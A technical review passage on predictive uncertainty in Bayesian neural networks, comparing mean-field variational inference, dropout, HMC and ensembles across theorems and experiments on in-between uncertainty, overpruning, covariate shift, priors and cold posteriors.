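Their theorem applies to a fully connected network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, in which every weight and bias has an independent Gaussian distribution. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ and a third input $r$ on the straight line between them. One of these conditions must also hold:

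- The line passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$.
- The line crosses, at a right angle, the plane where one of the inputs is zero, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$.

Then the variance of the network's output $f$ obeys

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the variance is 0.01 at $p$ and at $q$, it is at most 0.02 at $r$, so the standard deviation can rise only from 0.10 to 0.14, however wide the gap. When the network has a single input, the limit covers the whole gap between data at $-1$ and $1$, but only the stretch from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ if the data are at $-0.5$ and $2$. Researchers usually shift their data so that the average input is zero, which tends to put the origin among the data. The limit comes from the approximating family alone, so changing the prior or optimiser cannot remove it.

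The cause is the independence of the output weights. Hold the first layer fixed for a moment, and let $h_i(x)$ be the value of hidden unit $i$. The output is $\sum_i w_i h_i(x) + b$, and with independent weights its variance is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\, h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $h_i(x)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and curves upwards on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, so it cannot have a hump in the middle.

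Dependence between weights adds a term $2\,\mathrm{Cov}[w_i, w_j]\, h_i(x) h_j(x)$ to the output variance for each pair of units, and these terms can be negative. For example, a network could have one input and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x+1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x)$, where $w_1$ has a variance of 1 and $w_2$ always deviates from its mean twice as far as $w_1$ does, in the opposite direction. At $x = -1$ both units are zero, so the variance is zero. At $x = 0$ only $h_1$ is active, and the variance is 1. At $x = 1$ the units are 2 and 1, so the deviations cancel and the variance is zero again. If the weights were independent and the variance at $x = 0$ were still 1, the variance at $x = 1$ would be at least 4.

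In a mean-field network the first layer is random too, which adds a second part to the variance. This part need not be convex, but it obeys a similar restriction. The upper limit on the total variance rises from the larger of the two end values to their sum.

Monte Carlo dropout usually doesn't drop inputs, so the first layer's weights are fixed. Foong and colleagues proved that if such a network has one hidden layer, the variance of its output is a convex function of the input. On a straight line between two inputs, the variance therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.10 at both ends, it can't exceed 0.10 anywhere between them.

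Dropping inputs as well causes a different problem, which extra layers don't fix. Suppose a network has one input and drops it 5% of the time. When the input is dropped, the network's answer can't depend on it. Foong and colleagues showed that if the network's average predictions at two inputs differ by more than about 1.26, it can't be confident in both, with a standard deviation below 0.1 at each.

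### Tests against a reference

These limits would be harmless if the exact posterior also had no in-between uncertainty. Exact Bayesian linear regression, for instance, also has a convex variance. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the approximations with two references, HMC and a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and in regression its posterior can be computed exactly. With a suitable prior, a Bayesian network behaves more and more like a particular Gaussian process as its layers get wider.

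The test data formed two clusters in a two-dimensional input space, and the networks had 50 units per layer. HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with far more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters. Mean-field and dropout networks with one hidden layer were as confident in the gap as at the clusters. Their standard deviation in the gap was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, while at the clusters it was somewhat too large. The two-weight example showed the same pattern.

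Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already found the failure in real data. They sorted the examples by one input at a time, trained on the outer thirds and tested on the middle third. On two datasets, one about energy and one about naval propulsion, the mean-field network did about as badly as a single ordinary network, whose average log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of units below the best method's. With a gap of 12 units, the correct answer typically gets a probability density about 160,000 times lower.

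The best method was a linearised Laplace approximation, which includes all the covariances between weights and treats the output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of weights, so it is practical only for small networks. On random divisions of the same data, which most benchmarks use, mean-field was among the best methods. A random division puts few test points in gaps in the training data, so it can't expose mean-field's weakness there.

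Foong, Burt and colleagues also tested whether the lost uncertainty mattered for a decision, using the naval data for active learning. The dataset has 11,934 examples with 14 inputs each, and most of its variation lies along one direction, so many points lie roughly between others. Each model started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, each time taking the one with the highest predicted variance. The table compares the resulting test error with the error from choosing examples at random. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

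| Method and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, at random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, by uncertainty | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, at random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, by uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
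| Dropout, at random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network learned almost nothing from the examples it selected, though it did well when trained on random ones. It never sampled the clusters nearest the origin, where it was most confident, and kept sampling distant clusters it had already sampled heavily. The dropout network's uncertainty barely fell where it had gathered labels, so it kept selecting more examples from the same regions.

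Foong and colleagues chose this data set because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the result does not indicate how common the problem is. Exact inference in the infinitely wide version of the model cut the error to a third, which shows that the model and prior were sound and that the approximation caused the extra error.

As mean-field networks get deeper, the gap between choosing examples by uncertainty and choosing them at random narrows, but this is partly because the results with random examples get worse, from 0.15 to 0.32. No mean-field network trained on examples chosen by uncertainty did as well as the shallowest one trained on random examples.

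### What depth makes possible

The limit on in-between uncertainty applies to one hidden layer, and a second layer can remove it. The two-weight problem again gives a simple case. Insert a layer with two units that compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and let the output be

$$f(x) = (x_1 + x_2) + a\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $a$ is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71 and every other weight is practically fixed. All the weights are independent. At (3, 3) the prediction is 6 with no spread, and at (1, 0) it is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71. These are the exact posterior's predictions when the training answers have no noise. The extra layer has turned a dependence between two weights into the spread of one.

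Foong and colleagues proved a general version. For a mean-field or dropout network with two hidden layers of rectified linear units, choose any continuous function $g(x)$ for the average prediction and any continuous, non-negative function $v(x)$ for its variance. On any bounded region, some network in the family matches both as closely as desired. Their mean-field construction makes nearly all the weights almost certain and leaves one random output weight $u$, with mean 0 and variance 1:

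$$f(x) \approx g(x) + u\sqrt{v(x)}.$$

The function $v$ can be close to zero at the data and large in the gaps between data points. Networks with two hidden layers succeeded when trained directly to reproduce a variance curve with a hump, while networks with one hidden layer failed.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, used this to argue for mean-field methods. Researchers had distrusted independent weights since MacKay called them "no good because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters". But MacKay worked with small networks. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a deeper network with independent weights can match a shallower one with dependent weights while using less computation.

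Farquhar and colleagues start with networks that have no activation functions, where the layers multiply together into a single matrix. Even if every weight in every layer is independent, the entries of that product share factors and so depend on each other. With three or more layers, every pair of entries can be correlated. Three layers are also enough to reproduce any matrix Gaussian. They extend part of this to networks with activation functions, which behave like a single matrix in a small region around each input. The extension excludes standard rectified linear units, which can switch off completely, though they expect it to hold for those units in practice. The extension also shows only that correlations can arise, not that the network can produce the ones the posterior has.

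They also proved that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match the whole distribution of predictions at each input, not only its average and variance, if the second layer is wide enough. Farquhar later listed reasons not to expect training to produce such a match. It may require enormous width and very small weight variances, and such solutions may score poorly on the variational objective.

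If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, a weight with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001 adds 6.4 to the penalty for diverging from the prior, and a thousand such weights add about 6,400. The log-likelihood depends only on predictions at the training inputs, so predictions in the gaps between them do nothing to offset this penalty. In-between uncertainty therefore has to arise as a by-product of keeping the weights close to the prior.

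### How much the independence assumption costs in practice

Farquhar and colleagues looked for evidence that assuming independent weights does less harm in deeper networks. They ran HMC on networks of different depths, each with about 1,000 parameters, and fitted two Gaussians to the main cluster of sampled weights, one with correlations between the weights and one without. The difference in fit was large for shallow networks and almost vanished for deeper ones. However, some of the deepest networks predicted less accurately, and Farquhar and colleagues caution against relying on the samples from those networks.

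Farquhar also examined published HMC samples from larger networks. Most layers of a recurrent text model had nearly independent weights. The middle and later layers of an image network showed more correlation, but some of that correlation may be estimation error because each run had only 150 samples.

On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, variational inference with a full covariance matrix beat mean-field variational inference when the network had one hidden layer. Both methods did equally well with two or more hidden layers.

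For ImageNet, Farquhar compared published results from methods with and without covariances and found the differences small and inconsistent. That describes the accuracies well, but the calibration errors of SWAG less well. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights an optimiser passes through late in training, and including some covariances cut its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.020 on one network and from 0.057 to 0.028 on another. VOGN, which treats the weights as independent, had a lower calibration error (0.029) than Noisy K-FAC, which includes some covariances (0.080), but Osawa and colleagues had done little to tune Noisy K-FAC. None of these comparisons measured whether the sampled networks disagreed on the inputs where their predictions were unreliable.

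### What training selects

Foong and colleagues accept that deep mean-field networks can represent in-between uncertainty, but object that training doesn't produce the networks that do. When they repeated the two-cluster test with up to ten hidden layers, mean-field and dropout remained overconfident in the gap at every depth. HMC was too slow to converge beyond two layers, so the deeper tests used only the Gaussian process as a reference. A narrower prior reduced the overconfidence in the gap but made the networks more underconfident at the data. Networks with three hidden layers also lost uncertainty between random clusters in five dimensions.

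Such a failure could mean that the optimiser got stuck before reaching a good solution. To test this, the researchers started from a good solution by first training networks with two hidden layers to match the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, including the extra uncertainty in the gap. They then replaced that goal with the usual training objective in steps of 10% and continued training for another 100,000 iterations. The extra uncertainty disappeared even though the networks had started with it, so the objective must be at least partly responsible.

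Farquhar replies that these experiments used very small networks and data sets, and that the proven limit covers only regression and certain lines through the input space. The limit also weakens quickly as the input gains dimensions. For a point inside a box centred on the origin, the limit on the variance is the sum of the variances at all the corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so a standard deviation of 0.1 at each corner allows one of up to 3.2 inside. Images have many more dimensions, so the limit is practically meaningless for them.

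Farquhar also trained a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units that became much more uncertain in a gap in the training data, though less so than HMC. Farquhar got this result by trying different balances between the prior and the data, over a range from 0.1 to 100, whereas Foong and colleagues kept the standard balance. The two results are therefore compatible. A deep mean-field network can represent the uncertainty, and it may still do so after training if someone adjusts the objective. But they would need a reference such as HMC, or labelled examples from the gap, to know when the uncertainty is about right.

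### Hidden units that drop out of use

Training can also discard much of the network. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted a mean-field network with 50 hidden units to the Boston house prices. Only 11 units still affected the predictions after training, because the other 39 had output weights that were almost certainly zero. All the weights leading into those 39 units had returned to the prior.

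The penalty on divergence from the prior favors switching units off. Each unit in that network has 13 incoming weights and one output weight. If the output weight is fixed at zero, the incoming weights don't affect the predictions, so they can return to the prior and add nothing to the penalty. Suppose keeping the unit in use adds 1 to the penalty for each incoming weight, or 13 in all. Fixing the output weight near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, adds 4.1 under a prior with a standard deviation of 1. If the unit contributes only a little to the fit, switching it off gives a better score.

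A small data set should leave most output weights uncertain, but the variational posterior concentrates them at zero. The units with those weights are switched off, so they don't contribute to differences between the sampled networks' predictions.

Trippe and Turner checked that neither a bad model nor a bad starting point was causing units to switch off. They generated data from a network with 50 hidden units and started training at the true weights with little uncertainty. Many units still switched off, though fewer did when there were more data. The sampled functions looked like a few steps joined together, one for each remaining unit. On the Boston data, the averaged predictions fit the training examples less well as units switched off, which is a sign of underfitting.

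Trippe and Turner suspect that the same process explains why Blundell and colleagues could delete most of a digit classifier's weights with so little loss of accuracy. Blundell and colleagues presented this as useful compression, but Trippe and Turner consider it a shortcoming of variational inference.

Overpruning can also make a more flexible variational family perform worse. Trippe and Turner compared mean-field with a simpler method that gives the weights fixed amounts of noise, tuned on held-out data, and so can't switch units off by shrinking the weights' variances. They also tried Gaussians with full covariances within each layer. On yacht data, the average test log-likelihood was $-0.70$ with fixed noise, $-1.00$ with mean-field and $-2.26$ with full covariances. The order was the same on the Boston data, but mean-field was slightly ahead on concrete data. The full-covariance method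 was at a disadvantage because it could not use the local reparameterisation trick to reduce noise in training. Fixed noise isn't obviously a better basis for a warning, because it can't reflect which weights the data determine.

### Very wide networks

In a wide enough network, the penalty can overwhelm the data altogether. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a fixed data set, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior as the width increases. The exact posterior of the same network continues to fit the data. The proof covers fully connected networks of any depth whose activation function is odd ($\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$), as with tanh. It assumes Gaussian noise in the answers, a standard Gaussian prior, and layer outputs scaled to stay moderate as the width grows.

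The proof has three steps. With one hidden layer of $M$ units and $D$ inputs, a simple version runs as follows.

1. Random variation that is symmetric around zero averages out when it passes through an odd function. The average prediction can therefore differ from zero only if some weights have non-zero means, and those means add to the divergence from the prior. Writing $K$ for that divergence, the average prediction satisfies

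$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big| \le \frac{2K}{\sqrt{M}}\left(1 + \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{D}}\right).$$

2. The best posterior must score at least as well as the prior, which has no penalty to pay. There is a limit to how much any posterior can gain by fitting a fixed data set better, so $K$ has a ceiling that does not depend on the width.

3. With $K$ limited and $M$ growing, the average prediction shrinks to zero. A similar argument takes the variance back to its value under the prior. Moving away from the prior then achieves almost nothing, so $K$ falls to zero as well.

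If $K$ is 10 and $\|x\|/\sqrt{D}$ is 1, the limit on the average prediction is 4 at a width of 100, 0.4 at 10,000 and 0.04 at a million. In real networks, the average prediction can get close to zero at much smaller widths. Coker and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on two examples, with targets of $-1$ and $+1$. Beyond a width of about 1,000, the average predictions were within roughly 0.01 of zero.

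Networks sampled from the prior disagree even at the training inputs, so their disagreement doesn't indicate where the model has data. A warning based on a disagreement threshold would flag familiar inputs along with unfamiliar ones. In-between overconfidence has the opposite effect, because it can leave unfamiliar inputs between clusters of training data unflagged.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a wide enough network has some mean-field posterior whose predictions match those of the exact posterior as closely as desired. But in tanh networks, as the width grows with the data held fixed, the mean-field posterior with the best score reverts to the prior, which limits what one can conclude from the proof.

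The theorem often does not cover practical networks. When the data set grows along with the network, the guarantee holds only if the width grows faster than the square of the number of examples for one hidden layer, or faster than the fourth power for three. The theorem also fails for rectified linear units. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set that a network with these units could fit even when it was about four million units wide. On the other data sets they tried, however, networks with these units also fitted worse as they got wider, sometimes without approaching the prior.

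Many practitioners weight the divergence from the prior less than the theory prescribes, as Band and colleagues did for retinal scans. Coker and colleagues suggest that this may help by undoing the excessive penalty.

### Solutions that fit equally well but predict differently

A mean-field Gaussian has a single peak, but the exact posterior can have many, each around a different set of weights that fits the data. Some of these peaks give the same predictions, such as those produced by swapping hidden units. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) looked for peaks that give different predictions.

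The posterior of a two-layer network can be computed exactly if its inner weights are limited to a finite list of settings, 200,000 in the main experiments. Once the inner weights are fixed, the final layer is ordinary linear regression, so its posterior has a formula. The posterior predictive is then a weighted sum of 200,000 Gaussians, one for each setting, and settings that explain the training data better count for more.

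The result often had several separate peaks. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings kept a noticeable weight. With more inputs, and about as many training examples as hidden units, a single setting often dominated. For that case, Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 settings that all explained the training data equally well, and these also gave separate peaks.

Suppose two groups of solutions fit the data equally well, and for some new input one predicts 2 and the other predicts 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The full posterior predictive has a standard deviation of about 1.5, but an approximation that covers only one group has a standard deviation of 0.1 and gives no warning. Variational inference tends to produce such an approximation because its form of the KL divergence heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none. A single broad Gaussian over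 both groups would incur this penalty because it would put a lot of probability in the gap between them.

Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that, with a continuous prior, other solutions might fill the space between the peaks, but point out that an approximation built around one good solution would still understate the uncertainty. A proof by Farquhar and colleagues implies that a single peak in the weights can produce several peaks in the predictions if the network is deep enough, but it does not show that training would find those peaks.

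A more direct remedy is to train several variational networks from different random starts, so they can settle around different solutions. This may be why an ensemble of three mean-field networks did better than a single one on the Indian retinal scans.

An approximation that covers more solutions could also raise more false alarms. When Fisher and Marzouk increased the number of inputs, hidden units and training examples in proportion, the spread of the posterior predictive over their 1,000 equally good weight settings grew instead of shrinking. If larger networks with ordinary priors behave the same way, networks sampled from a more faithful approximation would disagree more, even on inputs where their average prediction is right.

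## Whether an exact posterior would know when it is wrong

Foong and colleagues found that on small problems, mean-field networks lose the uncertainty between clusters of data, while HMC keeps it. But a better approximation might not always give a better warning, because networks drawn from the exact posterior could still agree on a wrong answer or disagree about inputs that an ordinary network handles well. To test this, researchers needed something close to the exact posterior of a network large enough to be useful.

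### HMC on a modern image classifier

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. Their main test used a 20-layer classifier and 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each sample of the weights took about an hour and required 70,248 simulated steps, each using the gradient over all the training images. They ran three chains (separate runs from different random starts), discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for the ordinary network in the comparison.

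No test can prove that HMC has reached the exact posterior. For some weights, the three chains were clearly still sampling from different distributions. Their predictions, which matter more because the warning depends on them, matched much better. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images varied hardly more across the combined chains than within a single chain.

The table compares HMC with an ensemble of 50 networks, mean-field variational inference and one ordinary network. The corrupted images have the same 16 kinds of distortion that Ovadia and colleagues used. "Agreement" is the percentage of images on which a method's top answer matches HMC's. For HMC itself, it is the agreement between one chain and the other two.

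| Method | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, familiar images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 | 72.0 |

HMC was the most accurate method on familiar images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. On average, it trailed the single ordinary network on corrupted images by too little to mean much, but the ordinary network was ahead under severe corruption. Mean-field inference matched HMC's predictions less closely than the ensemble did, yet it beat HMC by more than four points on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that doing well on such images may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly. If so, mean-field's respectable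 results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in 2019 are not evidence that it had approximated the posterior well.

HMC was also tested on how well it could tell CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of object, HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 and the ensemble had 0.853. On SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, HMC had 0.881 and the ensemble again had 0.853. A specialised detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on SVHN. Despite its huge amount of computation, HMC was almost no better than the ensemble on CIFAR-100, and it remained far behind the detector on SVHN. The score in these tests was the softmax probability that the averaged prediction gave to its top class. Disagreement between the sampled networks lowers that probability, but so does ambiguity in the image,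 and a score based on disagreement alone might have done better or worse.

Poor accuracy on corrupted images would do less harm if the sampled networks disagreed about the images they got wrong. Izmailov and colleagues did not test this, but their figures give a hint. One chain gave a different top answer from the other two on 6% of familiar images and 14% of corrupted ones, while HMC's error rate rose from about 10% to 29%. Disagreement rose along with the errors, but these averages don't show whether it rose on the same images. The calibration results on corrupted images were mixed.

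A regression test was more encouraging. The training inputs came from three separate ranges, and HMC's predictions varied more between and beyond those ranges. The true function stayed within three standard deviations of the average prediction. But the researchers had generated that function with a network of the same design as the model, using weights drawn from the prior, so the test shows what a nearly exact posterior can do when its assumptions are correct.

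### A pixel that is always black

On clean images, HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single ordinary network, but on the most heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced such failures to weights that the training data do not constrain.

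Their simplest example is a corner pixel in the MNIST digits, which is black in every training image. Take a hidden unit that computes

$$h = \max(0,\; a + w x),$$

where $x$ is the brightness of the corner pixel, $w$ is its weight and $a$ is the contribution of everything else. Since $x$ is zero throughout training, $w$ has no effect on any training prediction, and the likelihood is the same for every value of $w$. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

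$$p(w \mid D) = p(w).$$

A million more digit images with black corners would not narrow this distribution. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pulls $w$ to zero, because that reduces the penalty without worsening the fit.

Suppose the prior on $w$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that $a = -1$ for some image, so the unit should be off. If corruption turns the corner pixel fully white, with $x = 1$, the ordinary network still outputs 0 because its $w$ is zero. In networks sampled from the posterior, the unit switches on 16% of the time, and its average output is 0.08. This effect is small for one pixel, but MNIST images have many pixels that are always black. If 100 of them turn white, they add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the unit's input. The unit then switches on in 46% of the sampled networks, and its average output is 3.5. Averaging over more networks does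 not remove this shift, because the unit sets negative inputs to zero, so they cannot cancel the positive ones.

The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is the same for every training input. In the two-weight example, where the model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and the two inputs are always equal in training, their difference is always zero, so the data leave $w_1 - w_2$ with its prior spread. That spread gives a useful warning at the input (1, 0) without changing the average prediction. In a network with hidden units, the spread also distorts the average prediction, which makes some answers wrong that would otherwise have been right.

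Izmailov and colleagues checked the explanation on MNIST. In the directions where the training digits hardly vary, the weights that HMC sampled had almost exactly their prior spread, while the ordinary network's weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation made HMC's predictions much worse but not the ordinary network's. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. The explanation also fits HMC's results across different corruptions. HMC performed reasonably well on rotated and shifted digits, which largely preserve the constant sums, and poorly on digits with random noise, which breaks them.

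Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network that has learned to ignore the constant directions. If mean-field inference fully minimised its objective, the weight of an always-black pixel would return to the prior, just as in the exact posterior. In the HMC study, however, mean-field training began from an ordinary trained network with small variances, and it may have stopped before those weights had drifted that far. Where several inputs depend on one another, the mean-field assumption narrows the distribution over the weights, as it did in the two-weight example. This removes the warning, but in a larger network it also removes much of the noise.

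Disagreement among the sampled networks would probably flag many of the images that HMC gets wrong for this reason, because the random weights differ between networks. But a hospital or school using the system might not welcome these warnings, since it would be sending images to people that a single ordinary network could have classified correctly.

### What the prior implies far from the data

Constant inputs make the posterior too uncertain to predict accurately, but a posterior can also be too certain. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that exact Bayesian inference need not give uncertain predictions far from the data. In its thought experiment, a model has only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which give different predictions for every input. Data from a limited region are enough to rule out $h$. The posterior then contains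 only $g$, so there is no disagreement on any input, however far it is from the data.

Whether disagreement grows with distance depends on the prior over functions, meaning the range of input-output curves that the network produces when its weights come from the prior. Compare two priors, each combined with one noiseless training example. Under the first, the function is a straight line through the origin with an unknown slope. One example away from the origin fixes the slope, and the variance is zero everywhere. Under the other, the function is a Gaussian process whose values at two inputs a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/2}$. With a prior variance of 1, the variance at a distance $d$ from the example is

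$$1 - e^{-d^2}.$$

The Gaussian process's predictive variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 from the data and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule exactly, but only the Gaussian process's uncertainty increases with distance from the data.

D'Angelo and Henning asked which of these priors ordinary networks resemble. They used the infinitely wide versions of several designs, whose posteriors they could compute exactly, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the sampled functions. With rectified linear units, the uncertainty did not follow the training data closely. With cosine units, it behaved much as it does under the distance-based prior. HMC on networks of moderate width gave similar results, so infinite width was not the cause. In another test, they gave the same network two different weight priors. Both versions fitted the data well but produced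 very different uncertainty away from it, so good performance on familiar inputs doesn't show which prior to trust elsewhere.

Most of these tests had one or two input dimensions. In a test on MNIST digits, an infinitely wide network was much more uncertain about one ordinary test digit than about one picture of clothing. The researchers had picked the digit with the highest uncertainty and the clothing picture with the lowest, so the comparison shows that such reversals happen but gives little evidence of how often.

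*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that changing the prior made ensembles better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles whose prior functions came from random networks with rectified linear units became confident between clusters of data, even though they predicted badly there. Those prior functions were almost straight over the range tested, so fitting the data also removed their variation in the gaps. Using prior functions that varied throughout the range raised the average AUROC for unfamiliar inputs from 0.749 to 0.844 across eight data sets.

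A prior that is uncertain everywhere can also generalise worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a repeating pattern with a distance-based prior and with one that assumed repetition. The prior that assumed repetition gave about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029, though both varied a good deal), but its uncertainty did not rise outside the training range. They see a trade-off between generalising well and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The lack of a rise in uncertainty may matter less when the aim is to warn of errors. If the pattern continues outside the training range, the confident predictions are right and flagging them would be a false alarm, but if it stops, the predictions will be wrong and still confident.

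More data may also weaken detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty concerns which label is right, and that it disappears as familiar examples accumulate and the posterior narrows. This holds for weights that the data constrain, but not for weights like those of the black pixel, which keep their prior spread however much data is added. The argument also fits the results in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025), where Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding scores from ordinary networks when there were no more than 5,000 training images.

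### Cold posteriors

A separate dispute concerns whether the posterior predicts well even on familiar data. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from a sharpened version of it,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is 1 for the true posterior. A value below 1 gives a cold posterior, which counts every training example $1/T$ times and also narrows a Gaussian prior. For a Gaussian posterior, cooling multiplies each standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$, so a temperature of 0.01 makes sampled networks ten times more alike.

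"How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" found that the true posterior predicted worse than a single ordinary network, both on CIFAR-10 and on film reviews. Cooling the posterior to below a tenth of the normal temperature made the CIFAR-10 predictions much better, and they stayed good even at a temperature of 0.0001. If the best predictions come from a posterior with most of its spread removed, perhaps much of that spread was never a sound measure of uncertainty. This makes it harder to justify using disagreement among sampled networks as a warning.

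The practice was already common. Many users of variational inference give the divergence from the prior less than its full weight, which amounts to cooling the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues include the VOGN experiments among their examples, because those experiments inflate the number of training examples, which has the same effect. They also traced the temperature in one earlier sampling paper to a programming mistake.

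*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* tested whether poor sampling explained why temperatures below 1 gave better predictions. It used data generated from a model's own prior, so that a temperature of 1 had to be best on average, and 1 was best with both the paper's sampler and HMC. The paper also examined the prior itself. A 20-layer network with weights drawn from it tended to assign every image to the same few classes, which nobody would believe in advance. Changing the prior's standard deviation did not remove the advantage of lower temperatures.

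In the HMC study, by contrast, Izmailov and colleagues obtained their good CIFAR-10 accuracy at a temperature of 1, and no other temperature they tried was better on film reviews. When they reran the earlier code without data augmentation (randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training images), cooling no longer helped on CIFAR-10. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) explains that the usual way of adding such copies undercounts the training data, so the model fits the labels too loosely and cooling compensates.

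Augmentation can't fully explain the effect, because the 2020 study also found it on film reviews, which were not augmented. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) produced the effect separately with augmentation, with a poor prior, and by keeping only examples on which several simulated labellers agreed. It grew stronger with less training data, when the prior matters more. The effect can also occur when the posterior is exact. They cite an example from Gaussian process regression in which cooling helps, even with exact inference, if the model assumes too much noise in the answers.

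Classifiers may also assume too much noise. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) gives a simplified calculation for 100 classes. If every set of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand, seeing one label raises the expected probability of that class from 1/100 to 2/101, or about 2%. This is far too cautious, because benchmark labels are nearly always right. At a temperature of 0.01, the label counts 100 times and the probability becomes 101/200, or about 50%. A real network learns more from each label because it shares its weights across images, but it still errs toward too much caution.

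Marek and colleagues corrected this without cooling the posterior. They used a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, and nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. Widening the Gaussian prior did not work, although it made networks drawn from that prior very confident.

In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) now attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and reject the view that the posterior is the wrong target. Some doubt remains. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work arguing that the effect depends on the network's architecture. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learned simple video games also did better at lower temperatures, even though they relied on uncertainty to explore.

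Cooling can also help by correcting an error in the mean-field approximation rather than in the exact posterior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that a cooled mean-field posterior can match the exact posterior's predictions. In the two-weight example with noisy answers, mean-field had a standard deviation of 0.14 at the training input (1, 1), where the exact value was 0.10, and a temperature of 0.5 corrects it. But at the unfamiliar input (1, 0), the same cooling lowers mean-field's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.07, when the exact value is 0.71. Someone who chose the temperature using familiar test data would see an improvement, but would weaken the warning on unfamiliar inputs, where it is most needed.

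### When no setting of the weights is right

The posterior divides its probability only among functions the model can express. If none of them is close to the truth, the model is misspecified, and more data will make the sampled networks converge on whichever wrong function fits best.

Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$, but the model is a straight line through the origin, $y = wx$. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the answers have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting slope is 0.75. After 10,000 examples, the posterior predicts 1.5 at $x = 2$ with a standard deviation of about 0.03, but the right answer is 4. A better sampler could not improve the warning, because the posterior is already exact.

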